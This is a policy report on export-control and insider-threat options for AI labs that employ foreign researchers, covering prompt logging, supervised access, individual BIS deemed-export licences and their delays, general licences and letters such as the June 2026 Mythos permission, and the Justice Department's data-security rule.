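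Four existing detectors did worse on ChimeraLog, the more realistic dataset, than on CERT. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 on CERT and from 0.69 to 0.82 on ChimeraLog. Detectors trained on CERT and tested on ChimeraLog typically flagged all the innocent activity as attacks. A lab should therefore distrust any product whose results come from CERT alone. One weakness of ChimeraLog is that attacks make up about a fifth of its entries, far more than in any real company.

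*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and missed thieves. Its method cut false alarms on the CERT data from about 80 a day to about six. A stricter method produced fewer than one every two days but caught almost nobody. The CERT data do not come from a real company, although the paper describes them that way, so the results are weak evidence of how many alarms a real lab would get.

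Language models can read emails, chat messages and login records together, which older detectors do badly. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten of them on a simulated company with one careless, one disgruntled and one malicious employee. Some models reached equally accurate final verdicts but differed about a hundredfold in how many false alarms they raised beforehand. The paper also found that requiring two separate warning signs before an investigation would always miss the careless employee, who left only one.

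None of these datasets seems to include employees' conversations with an AI model, so there is little public evidence on how well software can detect a suspicious prompt at a lab where hundreds of people write unusual prompts as part of their job.

### Privacy, volume and leaks that leave no record

A record of someone's prompts can reveal more than a list of the files she opened. People use chatbots to think aloud, and an employee may ask one about her health or how to complain about her manager. She may also fear that the company will use the log for other purposes. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a single-source report that OpenAI gives news stories about itself to a model that searches staff emails and Slack messages for the likely leaker. A safety researcher who wanted to raise a concern outside the company might worry that her prompts would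 be searched in the same way.

Logging could also make the research worse. A good evaluator tries things that look terrible out of context, and she may stop if each one could bring a call from security. A foreign evaluator has more to lose, because her right to stay in the country may depend on her job.

A lab can reduce these harms by comparing evaluators with other evaluators and by setting written limits on what it may use the logs for. Google's practice is a partial example. Facade excludes personal accounts, general web browsing and private meetings, and the company checks that certain categories of employee are not over-represented among those it flags. An AI lab should make that check for nationality and ethnicity. Full-text logging is easiest to justify for weapons and cyber evaluations, where controlled answers are most likely and few staff are involved, and harder to justify for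 every request to a coding assistant.

The number of alerts is a more manageable problem. Kantchelian and colleagues calculate that if a company logs 10 million events a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 10,000 alerts a day, which analysts would soon learn to ignore. Google reduces the number by ranking people instead of single events and by discounting unusual behaviour that several similar colleagues share.

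The logs themselves are worth stealing, because a complete record of weapons evaluations would hold a model's most dangerous answers in one place, along with the questions that produced them. Encryption and tight access reduce the risk. Keeping fewer records is the surest protection, but it leaves the lab with less evidence. This is another reason for a lab to keep the full text of a few sensitive projects rather than of everything.

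Access logs don't record what employees remember or say in conversation. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios in 2024 that such losses are hard to catch "short of having a camera that is always watching employees". Logs can still narrow the search after a leak by showing who had seen the information, but that list would be too long to help at a lab where all employees read each other's results.

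### Supervised access and Microsoft's digital escorts

A lab could have a trusted colleague watch sensitive work as it happens instead of reviewing a log later. ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft had done something similar for almost a decade on the Pentagon's cloud systems. Pentagon rules allowed only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle the most sensitive unclassified data, but many of Microsoft's engineers were abroad, including in China. So the company used "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances who worked on the engineers' behalf.

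An engineer in China took on a repair job, and an escort in the United States joined him on a video call. The engineer sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the Pentagon's system. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month.

The escorts often could not judge what they were pasting. The contractor advertised the job with pay starting at $18 an hour and required a clearance, but treated technical skills as a bonus. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the scheme, said an escort would have "no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. He described the benefit as "a recording and a witness". One escort was sure someone would eventually catch a harmful change, but did not know whether they would catch it before it did damage.

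Microsoft replied that the foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it also used automated code reviews and an internal approval process. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the scheme, said audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. ProPublica found no proof that any engineer had used the arrangement for an attack, though an attack that the escorts failed to recognise might have left little evidence for reporters to find.

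Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work that July. In September the Pentagon barred cloud companies from using staff in China on its systems and required escorts to be technically qualified in the work they supervise. ProPublica reports that the companies' logs must now record the escort, the person escorted and that person's country, along with the commands they ran and the settings they changed. In December Congress wrote into law a ban covering people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. Engineers in other countries can still work under escort.

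An AI lab could find better supervisors than Microsoft did, because a foreign researcher's colleagues usually understand her work. But their time is expensive, and a friend on the same team may not watch closely. Supervision would make most sense for rare and risky actions, such as moving a copy of the weights or switching off a safeguard. The lab could require a second qualified person to approve each step of these. Supervision would not replace a licence, because if a foreign evaluator reads a controlled answer, the lab has released it to her even if a US colleague is sitting beside her.

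## Individual BIS licences for named researchers

An individual BIS licence permits an employer to release specified technology to one named foreign person. Unless an exception applies, an AI lab needs one before a foreign evaluator reads model answers containing technology that BIS controls for her country. Government officials decide whether to grant the licence, whereas the lab itself writes its technology control plan, vets its staff and keeps its logs.

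### The case for a government decision on each person

The argument for licensing is that US officials, rather than labs, should decide whether each researcher may do controlled work. Officials can check a researcher against intelligence that a lab cannot see, and they may notice a pattern across companies, such as applicants to three labs who all worked for the same front company. A lab also has a commercial reason to trust someone it badly wants to hire. Unlike a nationality ban, individual decisions would let a Chinese citizen with a clean record do controlled work. Just Security favours such decisions for technology under the EAR.

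It is less clear how much intelligence goes into a typical decision. BIS's Information Triage Unit gathers information about the foreign parties to an application. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, the unit provided information on 629 applications in a year when BIS processed 37,943, or fewer than 2%. The share for Chinese researchers may have been higher, and the other departments can consult their own sources. WorldECR (2025) reports that BIS has since introduced an automated system that checks the foreign entities on every application against intelligence holdings. But this check finds only people on whom an agency already has a record, so it would probably miss a doctoral student recently recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

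### One application from start to finish

Suppose a lab wants a Chinese citizen on its cyber evaluation team to read test results that contain controlled information about intrusion software, which breaks into computers. The lab applies through BIS's online system on a form also used for shipments of goods, so it enters the researcher as the "ultimate consignee" and gives the export a dollar value, which can be $1. Under its 2024 guidelines, BIS sends back any application that names more than one foreign person.

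If the lab is also sponsoring her for a visa such as an H-1B, it must tell the immigration service that she needs a licence (Shipman & Goodwin, *New guidance for foreign employee export license applications*). Its lawyers should therefore have considered whether she needs one before she arrived.

In a letter of explanation, the lab identifies the technology by its code on the Commerce Control List. It explains what the researcher will do with the technology, where and in what form she will receive it, whom she will work with and what the lab hopes to gain. BIS does not accept "for research purposes" as a description. BIS also asks for a brief statement on whether comparable technology is available abroad. This statement could help an AI lab if a foreign open-weight model already gives similar results.

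The researcher's résumé must give her place of birth, every citizenship she holds, her degrees and publications, any military service, and the technical skills she acquired in each job. The lab must explain any gaps. The résumé can also mention family or property in the United States and any unusual skills. BIS considers all of this when judging the risk of diversion, not just the latest citizenship that determined whether she needed a licence.

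CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey report from a Washington think tank, sets out the official timetable. BIS has nine calendar days for an initial review, after which it may refer the application to other agencies, usually the departments of Defense, State and Energy. They have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the application goes to an Operating Committee of those three departments and Commerce and, if necessary, to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy. BIS must decide the case or refer it to the president within 90 days. The count pauses only in a few circumstances, such as while BIS waits for the lab to answer a question.

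Few licence applications reach a committee. In fiscal year 2023, the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases and escalated 45 of them.

BIS's policy is to approve a deemed-export application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the licence conditions. BIS also considers its general policy on the technology. If it intends to refuse, section 750.6 of the EAR requires it to give the applicant its reasons, as far as national security allows, and 20 days to respond. This is more protection than a researcher would have against an unexplained recommendation from a government vetting service. However, the applicant is the lab, not the researcher, and the lab might prefer to hire someone else rather than respond.

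### The usual conditions

BIS's 2024 guidelines set out the standard conditions of a deemed-export licence:

- The lab reports every year on the researcher's immigration and employment status. If she leaves, it gives the reason and her new employer, where it knows them.
- She certifies in writing that she understands the licence and will not pass on the technology without any authorisation she needs.
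- The lab has procedures to keep releases within the licence, and its senior export-control staff make sure that she complies. The technology control plan it submitted with the application would normally contain these procedures.
- The licence is valid only while she has a valid visa and permission to work.

BIS can add other conditions, and these can be strict. Under an older version of its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Nationals*, employers could release only what the person needed for the role in the application, and anything further required new approval. The licence lasted two years. Chip designers could not receive technology more advanced than the 65-nanometre generation. The same list of conditions barred access to "neutral network technology", presumably a misprint for neural networks, so BIS was using individual licences to restrict AI knowledge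 long before today's large models existed.

These conditions do little to stop a researcher from sharing what she remembers. If she takes a job in Shanghai, her promise still binds her, but BIS may not receive the lab's report until months after she has left.

### What the researcher may do while she waits

BIS notes in its answers to employers' questions that the EAR do not regulate hiring, so the lab can employ her while BIS considers the application. She can use published information and work on anything that needs no licence. On the cyber team, she could write test questions as long as nobody shows her the controlled answers.

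The lab must also make sure she cannot open those answers herself. Intevac, a Californian company, failed to do this in 2007. A Russian engineer at its headquarters had a login for a server that held controlled drawings and parts data for equipment used to make hard disks. BIS's *Order Relating to Intevac, Inc* dates the first violation from January to May that year. Intevac discovered the problem and applied for a licence on 5 June, but the engineer could still reach the files. BIS counted three more releases, on 25 June, 12 July and 27 August. It granted the licence on 20 September, 107 days after the application.

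BIS approved the engineer but penalised Intevac for not waiting for the licence. In 2014 the company paid $115,000 to settle five charges, without admitting or denying them. The fifth concerned a Chinese employee who had opened a controlled file on a company server from Intevac's subsidiary in Shenzhen. Intevac had reported itself for the releases to the engineer, but BIS treated the three made while the application was pending as knowing violations, and as an aggravating factor, because the company, having applied for a licence, knew it needed one.

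The law firm Orrick's *U.S. Government Penalizes Company for Alleged "Deemed Export"* (2014) warned that on BIS's reasoning a company could break the rules merely by storing technical information. BIS's order describes a login that enabled the engineer to view and print the drawings, but does not record whether he opened them on the three dates. Since 2016 BIS has taken the position that potential access is not a release, so a company could now contest such a charge more easily. A lab would still be unwise to rely on that, because if it removes the researcher's permission to open the folder, it will not have to prove later that she never opened it.

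### Approvals, denials and days taken

The latest deemed-export statistics that BIS lists cover 2018 to 2022, before the recent slowdown. The headline totals in its annual reports count researchers and shipments of goods together, so they give only a rough idea of how a researcher's application would fare. The totals for 2024 and 2025 come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, and the figures for 2022 come from congressional testimony that the South China Morning Post reported.

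| Applications | Number processed | Approved | Denied | Returned without a decision | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involving China, fiscal 2022 | – | 69.9% | 30.1%, including returned | – | 77 |
| All, fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 85% | 2% | 13% | 38 |
| All, calendar 2024 | – | – | – | – | 60 |
| All, calendar 2025 | about 30,500 | – | – | – | 62 |

The approval rate depends on whether one counts the applications that BIS returned without a decision, a problem that CSET's *BIS best data practices* discusses. In 2023, BIS approved 85% of applications if the returned ones are included and 98% if they are left out. The 85% figure is more useful for a lab, because an applicant whose application is returned after two months still has no licence.

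Chinese nationals will probably wait longer than average. In 2022, applications involving China took nearly twice the 40-day average for all applications. If the same ratio held in 2025, applications involving China would have taken about 120 days. But most of these applications probably concerned goods, and a researcher in the US may be easier or harder to assess than a factory in China.

### The backlog in 2025 and 2026

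The average also leaves out applications still pending at BIS. If officials decide the easy cases and set the hard ones aside, the published average can stay near 60 days while some applicants wait for years. *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade group for US companies in China, found that some companies had licences pending for one to two years. Most (56%) said that comparable applications had taken one to three months under the previous administration. Only 30% thought that BIS largely followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for the other export-control agencies.

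Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made similar complaints to Commerce in a letter published in July (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She wrote that the department had lost roughly 20% of its staff, and cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely and that its head, Kessler, might be adding to the delay by reviewing large numbers of documents himself. She also asked whether the two committees that settle disputes between departments were still meeting regularly. If they were not, an application on which Defense and Commerce disagreed might stall.

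BIS rejects much of this. It says it processes applications "expeditiously", that its average remains well below the 90-day limit, and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025. It also says it has stopped the previous administration's "rubber-stamping" of licences. According to its figures, most of the rise from 38 days had happened by 2024, before the present leadership arrived, which complicates Warren's account. The figures do not resolve the complaints of companies whose applications are still open.

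BIS's staffing grew until recently. Its funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Much of the latest money went to controls on Russia and a new office for telecommunications supply chains, neither of which would help an AI lab. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needs. BIS would therefore struggle to meet a sudden demand for reviewers who understand AI.

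### What licences for a few hundred researchers at each lab would add

At the lab in the worked example, only three people needed a BIS licence. Five such labs would file 15 applications, adding little to BIS's workload. Each lab would file hundreds only if BIS controlled unreleased models as a whole, as it did with Anthropic's two models in June.

If five large labs each had to license 300 researchers, they would file 1,500 applications, about 5% of the number BIS processed in 2025. The volume alone looks manageable, since BIS processed about 7,400 more applications in 2023 than in 2025. But for each of the 1,500, someone would have to read the researcher's life history and assess a description of unfamiliar research, and many applications would probably also go to three other departments.

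The labs would bear more of the burden. If each licence took 62 days, the 2025 average, the 1,500 researchers would wait a total of about 255 years. They could do other work in that time, and labs could apply for licences for new staff before they started. The timing would matter more for existing staff. If the requirement came into force overnight, as in June, all 1,500 would have to stop their licensable work at the same time, and the backlog of applications would lengthen the average wait.

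These figures assume one application per person. If researchers needed a new licence every quarter because their work had changed, the labs would file 6,000 applications a year, about a fifth of BIS's current total.

### A licence for work that changes every week

The most serious practical objection to individual licences is that a licence describing an AI researcher's work might be out of date before BIS approves it. An engineer in a chip factory may work on one manufacturing process for years, so an employer can describe it in an application. An AI researcher may test a new version of a model on Monday, help a colleague train it on Wednesday and be on another project by the end of the month.

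The objection is weaker than it looks for an evaluator, because her licence would name the controlled technology, not the model that produces it. If BIS allowed her to receive information on intrusion software, she could probably keep receiving it after the lab replaced the model, as long as her role stayed the same. One licence can also cover several kinds of technology. BIS's older standard conditions named 26 entries on the Commerce Control List that a licence might include. The lab could therefore apply for every subject her evaluations were likely to touch, although the agencies might refuse a longer list than she needed.

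A change of subject would be harder to deal with. If she moved to tests that might reveal controlled radar technology, she would need further approval. If each approval took 62 days, two such moves a year would keep her from part of her new work for about four months. Managers would soon learn to give urgent projects to US citizens. A model might also unexpectedly produce controlled information in a field that the licence did not mention, and the lab could not have applied for approval in advance.

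The lab may not know which classification code to put on the form. It can ask BIS for an official classification, but BIS took an average of 201 days to answer such requests in the 2023 fiscal year. A lab that waited for the answer and then applied for a licence could easily spend nine months, by which time it might have released the model to the public.

There is no list entry for model weights, so if BIS demanded licences through an is-informed letter, it would presumably identify the model by name, as Commerce did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The lab's next model would then need a new letter and new licences, or would fall outside the control. BIS could avoid this by defining a range of models and setting a ceiling, much as it once limited chip designers to a particular generation. Training compute would be easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to what an evaluator can learn from a model.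 A ceiling would also exclude foreign researchers from the newest model, which is usually the one the lab most wants them to work on.

### Two decades of official reviews

Official reviewers have disagreed since 2004 about whether the deemed-export rules are too loose or misdirected. That year, the Commerce inspector general warned that the controls might not stop sensitive transfers and wanted BIS to tighten them. One recommendation was to consider a person's country of birth instead of their most recent citizenship, which would have meant treating the Chinese-born Canadian researcher as Chinese. Universities and companies objected, and in 2006 BIS decided to keep the existing test.

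BIS then consulted an outside panel, the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, which reported in December 2007. Its members thought the rule no longer served its purpose and the government should replace it. They wanted BIS to concentrate on fewer, truly sensitive technologies, ease the requirements for organisations with a good compliance record, and consider a person's wider ties as well as citizenship. BIS asked for public comments on some of these ideas but kept the basic rule.

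In 2011 GAO examined a different weakness, that BIS sees only the employers who apply for licences. GAO wanted Commerce to do more to find unlicensed releases, including through immigration records. That February the immigration service began requiring employers to state on certain work-visa petitions whether the job would need an export licence. This makes employers consider the question, but the government still depends on them to answer it correctly.

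In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced computing and chipmaking technology to China but left deemed exports out of some of the new licence requirements. A US company could then show the technology to a Chinese engineer in California without a licence, unless another control applied. A year later Arthur Scott, an assistant inspector general at Commerce, warned the head of BIS in *Management Alert* (2023) that the exclusion could pose a significant risk of releasing technology to China's military.

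The Commerce Department OIG's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) judged BIS's approval process adequate for reducing the risk of improper exports to China, but found that BIS had still not minimised the risk of unauthorised releases. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS can better minimize risk of unauthorized releases to China, report says*, the auditors checked 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that BIS had approved over five years, and found none that broke the regulations.

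If the auditors chose the 76 approvals at random, finding none that were improper makes it unlikely that more than about 4% of all approvals were, but 4% would still be about 700 licences. The auditors were also checking whether officials had followed the rules, and an official can follow every rule and still license a spy. The reviews provide much more evidence about gaps in coverage than about the quality of individual decisions. They give little reason to think that licensing officers are careless, and they include no count of the leaks that licences have prevented.

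### The ITAR's policy of denial

The State Department decides on licences for weapons data. Its policy under section 126.1 of the ITAR is to deny licences for China, so it does not weigh a Chinese citizen's record in the way that BIS can. The policy partly reflects sanctions that Congress imposed after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989. The president can waive these sanctions in the national interest, but an AI lab could hardly plan its staffing around a waiver.

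The main argument for individual licences therefore fails under this policy in the cases where the information is most dangerous. A researcher would be refused even if intelligence agencies had watched her for ten years and found nothing against her. The policy can also apply to people whom BIS would treat as citizens of another country, because past citizenships count under the ITAR. Researchers with green cards avoid the problem under both sets of rules.

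A BIS licence would not protect the lab if the evaluator received weapons data by mistake. The lab can ask the State Department to rule on which regulations cover an item, but it cannot get a ruling on an answer the model has not yet produced. If the lab later finds that she has received such data, it must inform the State Department immediately, because section 126.1 requires this of anyone who knows of a transfer to a listed country.

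## Standing permissions with conditions

The government can decide in advance that a class of people may receive a technology if their employer meets stated conditions. The employer then determines who belongs to the class, so a new researcher can start without waiting for an individual government review, which can take months. US agencies have used at least five versions of this approach. They differ mainly in whether permission depends on the employee's country, the employer's identity or the employer's security.

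### Exceptions for nationals of partner countries

The simplest standing permission depends on the employee's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, a rule that took effect in September 2024, introduced worldwide licence requirements for certain quantum computers, chipmaking technology and metal 3D printers. But it exempted deemed exports of much of the related know-how unless the person's latest citizenship or permanent residency was in Country Group D:1 or D:5, which include China and Russia. The Chinese-born researcher with Canadian citizenship would need no licence, and her employer would only have to check her documents.

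The same rule created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, for countries whose governments have adopted equivalent controls. BIS lists the eligible countries for each item on its website. The main condition therefore applies to the partner's government, not to the company that shares the technology. BIS also made most other licence exceptions unavailable for these items.

An employer that applies an exclusion or exception to the wrong person or item has made an unlicensed export and faces the usual penalties. If BIS created a similar licence exception for AI models, allies would have to adopt matching controls on those models before they could benefit. BIS could exclude nationals of partner countries from a new control without waiting for allies to act, but neither measure would help Chinese citizens.

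### The 2024 general licence for quantum and chip staff

BIS dealt separately with people from China and the other D:1 and D:5 countries who worked for US quantum and chip companies, by issuing a general licence in General Order No. 6, part of the September 2024 rule. Anyone who meets the terms of a general licence may use it without applying.

A company may share quantum technology with employees from these countries, including new hires, unless they appear on a government list of restricted people. The licence for gate-all-around transistors, a design used in advanced chips, covers only employees and contractors who already had jobs on 6 September 2024. They may also receive later versions of the technology. A Chinese engineer hired a month later would need an individual licence, and BIS's stated policy is to presume denial for exports of this technology to China. The text does not make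 clear whether an engineer keeps the permission after moving to a rival company.

In return, companies must report to BIS by 1 February each year. They must also tell BIS within 30 days when one of these employees leaves and, if they know, whether the employee is going to a D:1 or D:5 country or to another US employer. The annual quantum report must include everything about the person that a deemed-export licence application would contain, but BIS receives this information only after the person has had access. The chip report need only cover the technology, the parties involved and the product the technology is for.

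A company that fails to file a quantum report, or falsifies or omits information, violates the EAR. BIS can also require a licence for one employee's continued access, without ending the permission for her colleagues, if her access appears inconsistent with national security.

BIS explained why it trusted these two industries. More than half of US degrees in quantum-related fields go to temporary residents, and BIS thought a licence requirement for staff from D:1 and D:5 countries would be "devastating" to progress. Chip companies already had strong commercial reasons to limit access, vet employees and make them sign non-disclosure agreements. For 3D printing, BIS said it lacked comparable information, so it protected existing staff but gave new hires from these countries no general licence. To get treatment similar to that of the quantum and chip industries, the AI industry would probably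 have to supply figures on its workforce.

BIS treated the quantum permission as open to change. It asked companies how many people would need licences if it withdrew the permission, which countries those people came from, and whether the change would affect where companies put their research.

### The employee carve-out in the 2025 weights rule

BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 exempted deemed exports of model weights to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied destinations. The permission depended on the employer, not the employee's nationality, so a Chinese citizen and a Canadian at the same lab would have had the same access.

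BIS attached no reporting, vetting or logging duties to this carve-out, even for a Chinese citizen accessing weights in San Francisco. By contrast, a lab that used the rule's licence exception to store weights in Norway, a US ally, had to ensure that the recipient had specified security measures.

The wording also left it unclear who qualified. In its introduction to the rule, BIS referred to anyone "employed by" an eligible company, but the binding text required a "permanent regular employee", a term BIS took from elsewhere in the EAR. In the 2024 rule, BIS had given new hires as an example of people who might not fit that term. A lab would therefore have had to check whether the term covered a recent recruit, a summer intern or an outside evaluator.

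The other problem was that a company qualified if it *or* its ultimate parent had its headquarters in an eligible place. Read literally, that included a California-based company with a parent in Beijing, although BIS warned elsewhere in the rule about Chinese firms acting through foreign subsidiaries.

BIS set no special penalty for misusing the carve-out. If a lab's release of the weights to a foreign person fell outside the carve-out, the lab would have needed a licence. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody found out how well this worked.

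### The letter of 26 June 2026

Lutnick gave named organisations permission to use Mythos 5 two weeks after he restricted Anthropic's models. According to the letter's text in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 institutions were approved, including major companies and government agencies.

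The quoted wording does not distinguish by nationality. A Chinese citizen at Anthropic regained access on the same terms as a British colleague, while a British citizen at an unlisted company still needed a licence. The letter did not cover Fable 5.

Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards. The published passages do not require the company to vet its foreign staff, log their use or report when they leave, and they contain no procedure for a breach. Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirement if circumstances changed, and to change the list of organisations "at any time". The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) quotes him as saying that the other requirements remained in effect. Supplying Mythos to anyone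 outside the permission could therefore still bring the penalties threatened in the original order.

The arrangement lasted four days before Lutnick withdrew the whole licence requirement. That was too short to tell whether such a permission is safe, but Commerce demonstrated that it can quickly exempt an entire workforce.

### The Justice Department's data-security rule

The Justice Department's rule (28 CFR Part 202) protects data about Americans rather than technology. It is still a useful model for AI labs, because whether an employer may employ someone tied to a rival state depends on its security measures. The department's compliance guide, *Data Security Program* (2025), says the programme establishes "what are effectively export controls". These controls cover large collections of sensitive personal data, such as health and financial records, and some data about government sites and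 staff.

The rule names six countries of concern: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Whether someone is a "covered person" depends mainly on residence and employer, not citizenship. The term includes foreigners who live primarily in one of these countries or work for its government or companies, as well as anyone the department designates. A Chinese citizen who has moved to California to work for a US lab would not normally be covered, but one who works for the same lab from Shanghai would be.

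An employer may give a covered person a job with access to the data only if the employer meets the government's security requirements. eCFR's *Employment agreement* gives the example of a data scientist in a country of concern who builds an AI assistant for a US financial company and can download customers' records in bulk. The company may employ him if it meets those requirements. It could not give him access to bulk human genetic data without a licence or an exemption, however good its security.

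Mondaq's *DOJ's Bulk Data Transaction Rule* lists four duties for the employer: meeting the security requirements, running a compliance programme, conducting regular audits and keeping records. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* calls for processes for using logs, and for identity management that shows who may have access to which data. An employer may also have to encrypt the data or process it so that the employee cannot see the protected information. The permission therefore allows the company to hire the person but requires it to limit what he can see.

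An employer cannot replace the official requirements with controls it considers adequate. CustomsMobile's *Authorization to conduct restricted transactions*, which reproduces this part of the rule, gives the example of a company that hires a covered person to store health data and uses its own controls instead of the required ones. The transaction is prohibited even if no data leaks. Companies that try to evade the rule can face civil or criminal penalties.

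### Who could keep working under each model

The table applies each set of terms to three people who live in the United States and work for a US lab. Each row assumes that BIS has placed a new control on the lab's models and adopted only the terms in that row.

| Terms | Chinese-born Canadian | Chinese citizen already employed | Chinese citizen hired a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion for partner nationals | Free to work | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
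| General licence, quantum terms | Free to work | May work; lab reports | May work; lab reports |
| General licence, chip terms | Free to work | May work; lab reports | Needs a licence |
| 2025 employee carve-out | May work | May work | May work once a permanent regular employee |
| 26 June letter | May work if the lab is named | May work if the lab is named | Presumably may work if the lab is named |
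| Justice Department rule | Normally not covered | Normally not covered | Normally not covered |

At the invented lab with 1,000 technical staff, 280 foreign employees use unreleased models, run sensitive evaluations or handle weights. If a quarter of them are Chinese citizens and none of the others are from a D:1 or D:5 country, an exclusion for partner nationals would exempt 210 of them and leave 70 needing licences.

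Under the quantum terms, all 280 could continue and the lab would report on the 70. BIS estimates that paperwork for licence exceptions and exclusions takes an average of 1.5 hours per submission, so 70 reports a year would take 105 hours. A report as detailed as a licence application could take longer.

The chip terms would protect the same 70 people at first. But if a fifth of the original 70 left each year and the lab replaced them with other Chinese citizens who stayed, 14 replacements would need licences after one year and 28 after two. A permission limited to existing employees therefore avoids immediate disruption but gradually restricts hiring.

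### Possible terms for AI labs

Model weights have no entry on the control list, so BIS would have to create a control before it could issue an exception to it. Labs might reasonably prefer to leave things as they are. The argument for a rule is that without one, BIS could impose a control by letter overnight, as it did in June, with no permission in place for foreign researchers.

A workable rule could combine terms from the five models:

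- BIS defines the covered models by published technical criteria, so every lab that trains one is subject to the same rule.
- The permission covers employees and long-term contractors who live in the United States, whatever their nationality, unless they are on a government list of restricted people. New hires qualify immediately.
- A lab qualifies only if both it and its ultimate parent have their headquarters in the United States or a listed ally.
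- The government sets the security requirements, including logs and limits on copying weights, and an outside auditor checks them every year.
- The lab submits its technology control plan once for approval, and BIS answers within 30 days.
- The lab reports each year on staff from D:1 and D:5 countries, using the information in a licence application. It reports departures within 30 days and suspected diversion within 14.

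The approval step resembles one that BIS offered to data-centre operators in the AI Diffusion Rule. An operator based in the United States or an allied destination could apply once for permission to receive advanced chips around the world. BIS promised to decide complete applications within 30 days and to demand nothing beyond the published requirements. The 14-day deadline comes from the Justice Department's rule, which applies it to suspected breaches of contracts that forbid reselling data to countries of concern.

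The consequences of a breach should depend on what went wrong. A late report might lead to a fine without stopping anyone's work. If BIS had doubts about one researcher, it could require a licence for her alone. It should first give reasons and time to respond, as it does before refusing an application. The lab would lose the permission for everyone only if it falsified reports or ignored the security requirements. No BIS rule could authorise access to weapons data controlled under the ITAR, so some evaluators would still need approval from the State Department or have to do different work.

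### Proposals for a published rule

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests a temporary 0Y521 control but proposes no terms for foreign staff. BIS could include a standing permission for them in the rule that imposes the control.

Officials have also taken steps that could lead to a rule. Kessler has predicted more rules on frontier models, and the June executive order required agencies to create a formal process for assessing models' cyber capabilities. BIS could use that process to decide which models to control. But BIS's November rule on chips did not replace the old entry for weights.

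Once officials have agreed on a rule, publishing it need not take much longer than sending a letter. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual notice and comment period, and the September 2024 rule took effect on the day of publication. BIS gave companies 60 more days to comply with some of the quantum controls and asked for comments afterwards.

### Trusting labs to police themselves

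Under a standing permission, a researcher gets access before any official has considered her case. BIS may not learn that an engineer has moved to Shenzhen until a month after she left. A report after the fact does little to reassure people who want to exclude foreign nationals because stolen weights cannot be recovered.

The government would also depend on the lab to tell the truth and to look for problems. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, warns that companies are becoming gatekeepers for strategic technology while their commercial incentives may differ from the public interest. BIS's argument about chip companies partly addresses this concern, since a lab would lose a lot if a rival stole its weights. But the lab may gain from sharing restricted test results quickly among its own staff, even when that breaks the rules.

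The Justice Department's approach addresses this better than the June letter did, because the employer must follow official requirements and pay for audits. An auditor can check, for example, whether the lab removed a departing employee's access. BIS could also require a government check before access for the 40 foreign employees who handle raw weights at the example lab. That would bring back some of the delay of individual licences, but only for one in seven of the 280.

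### Letters to chosen companies

The June letter gave Anthropic and its approved partners an advantage that other organisations had no published way to obtain. The public learned the letter's terms from journalists who had seen it. A security company left off the list could not read the criteria and change its practices to meet them. Semafor described the framework as "being built on the fly" and reported frustration among European officials. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its own short list of government-approved partners.

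A Commerce Department spokesman defended the speed of the process. The government might also have good reason to withhold the names of infrastructure operators that use a powerful hacking model, but that wouldn't justify withholding the conditions for gaining access to it.

### Leaving out Chinese nationals

Permissions based on partner countries exclude Chinese citizens by design, and the chip terms exclude those hired later. For a Chinese citizen in the United States, such a rule could therefore have nearly the same effect as a nationality ban, although she could still apply for an individual licence.

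BIS allowed US companies to share quantum technology with Chinese employees because it thought the field needed them, and in the 2025 weights rule it ignored employees' nationality. A similar permission for AI labs would therefore have legal precedent, but the precedents don't show that it would be safe, because BIS has given no figures on leaks by the employees covered. Political support might also be harder to find, since senators in 2026 were urging the Energy Department to remove Chinese citizens from its laboratories.

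## The case for the same security rules for all staff

Every export-control tool starts from an employee's citizenship or immigration status. The alternative is to limit what any one person can take out of the lab, regardless of nationality, because a US citizen can copy model weights as easily as a foreign colleague can.

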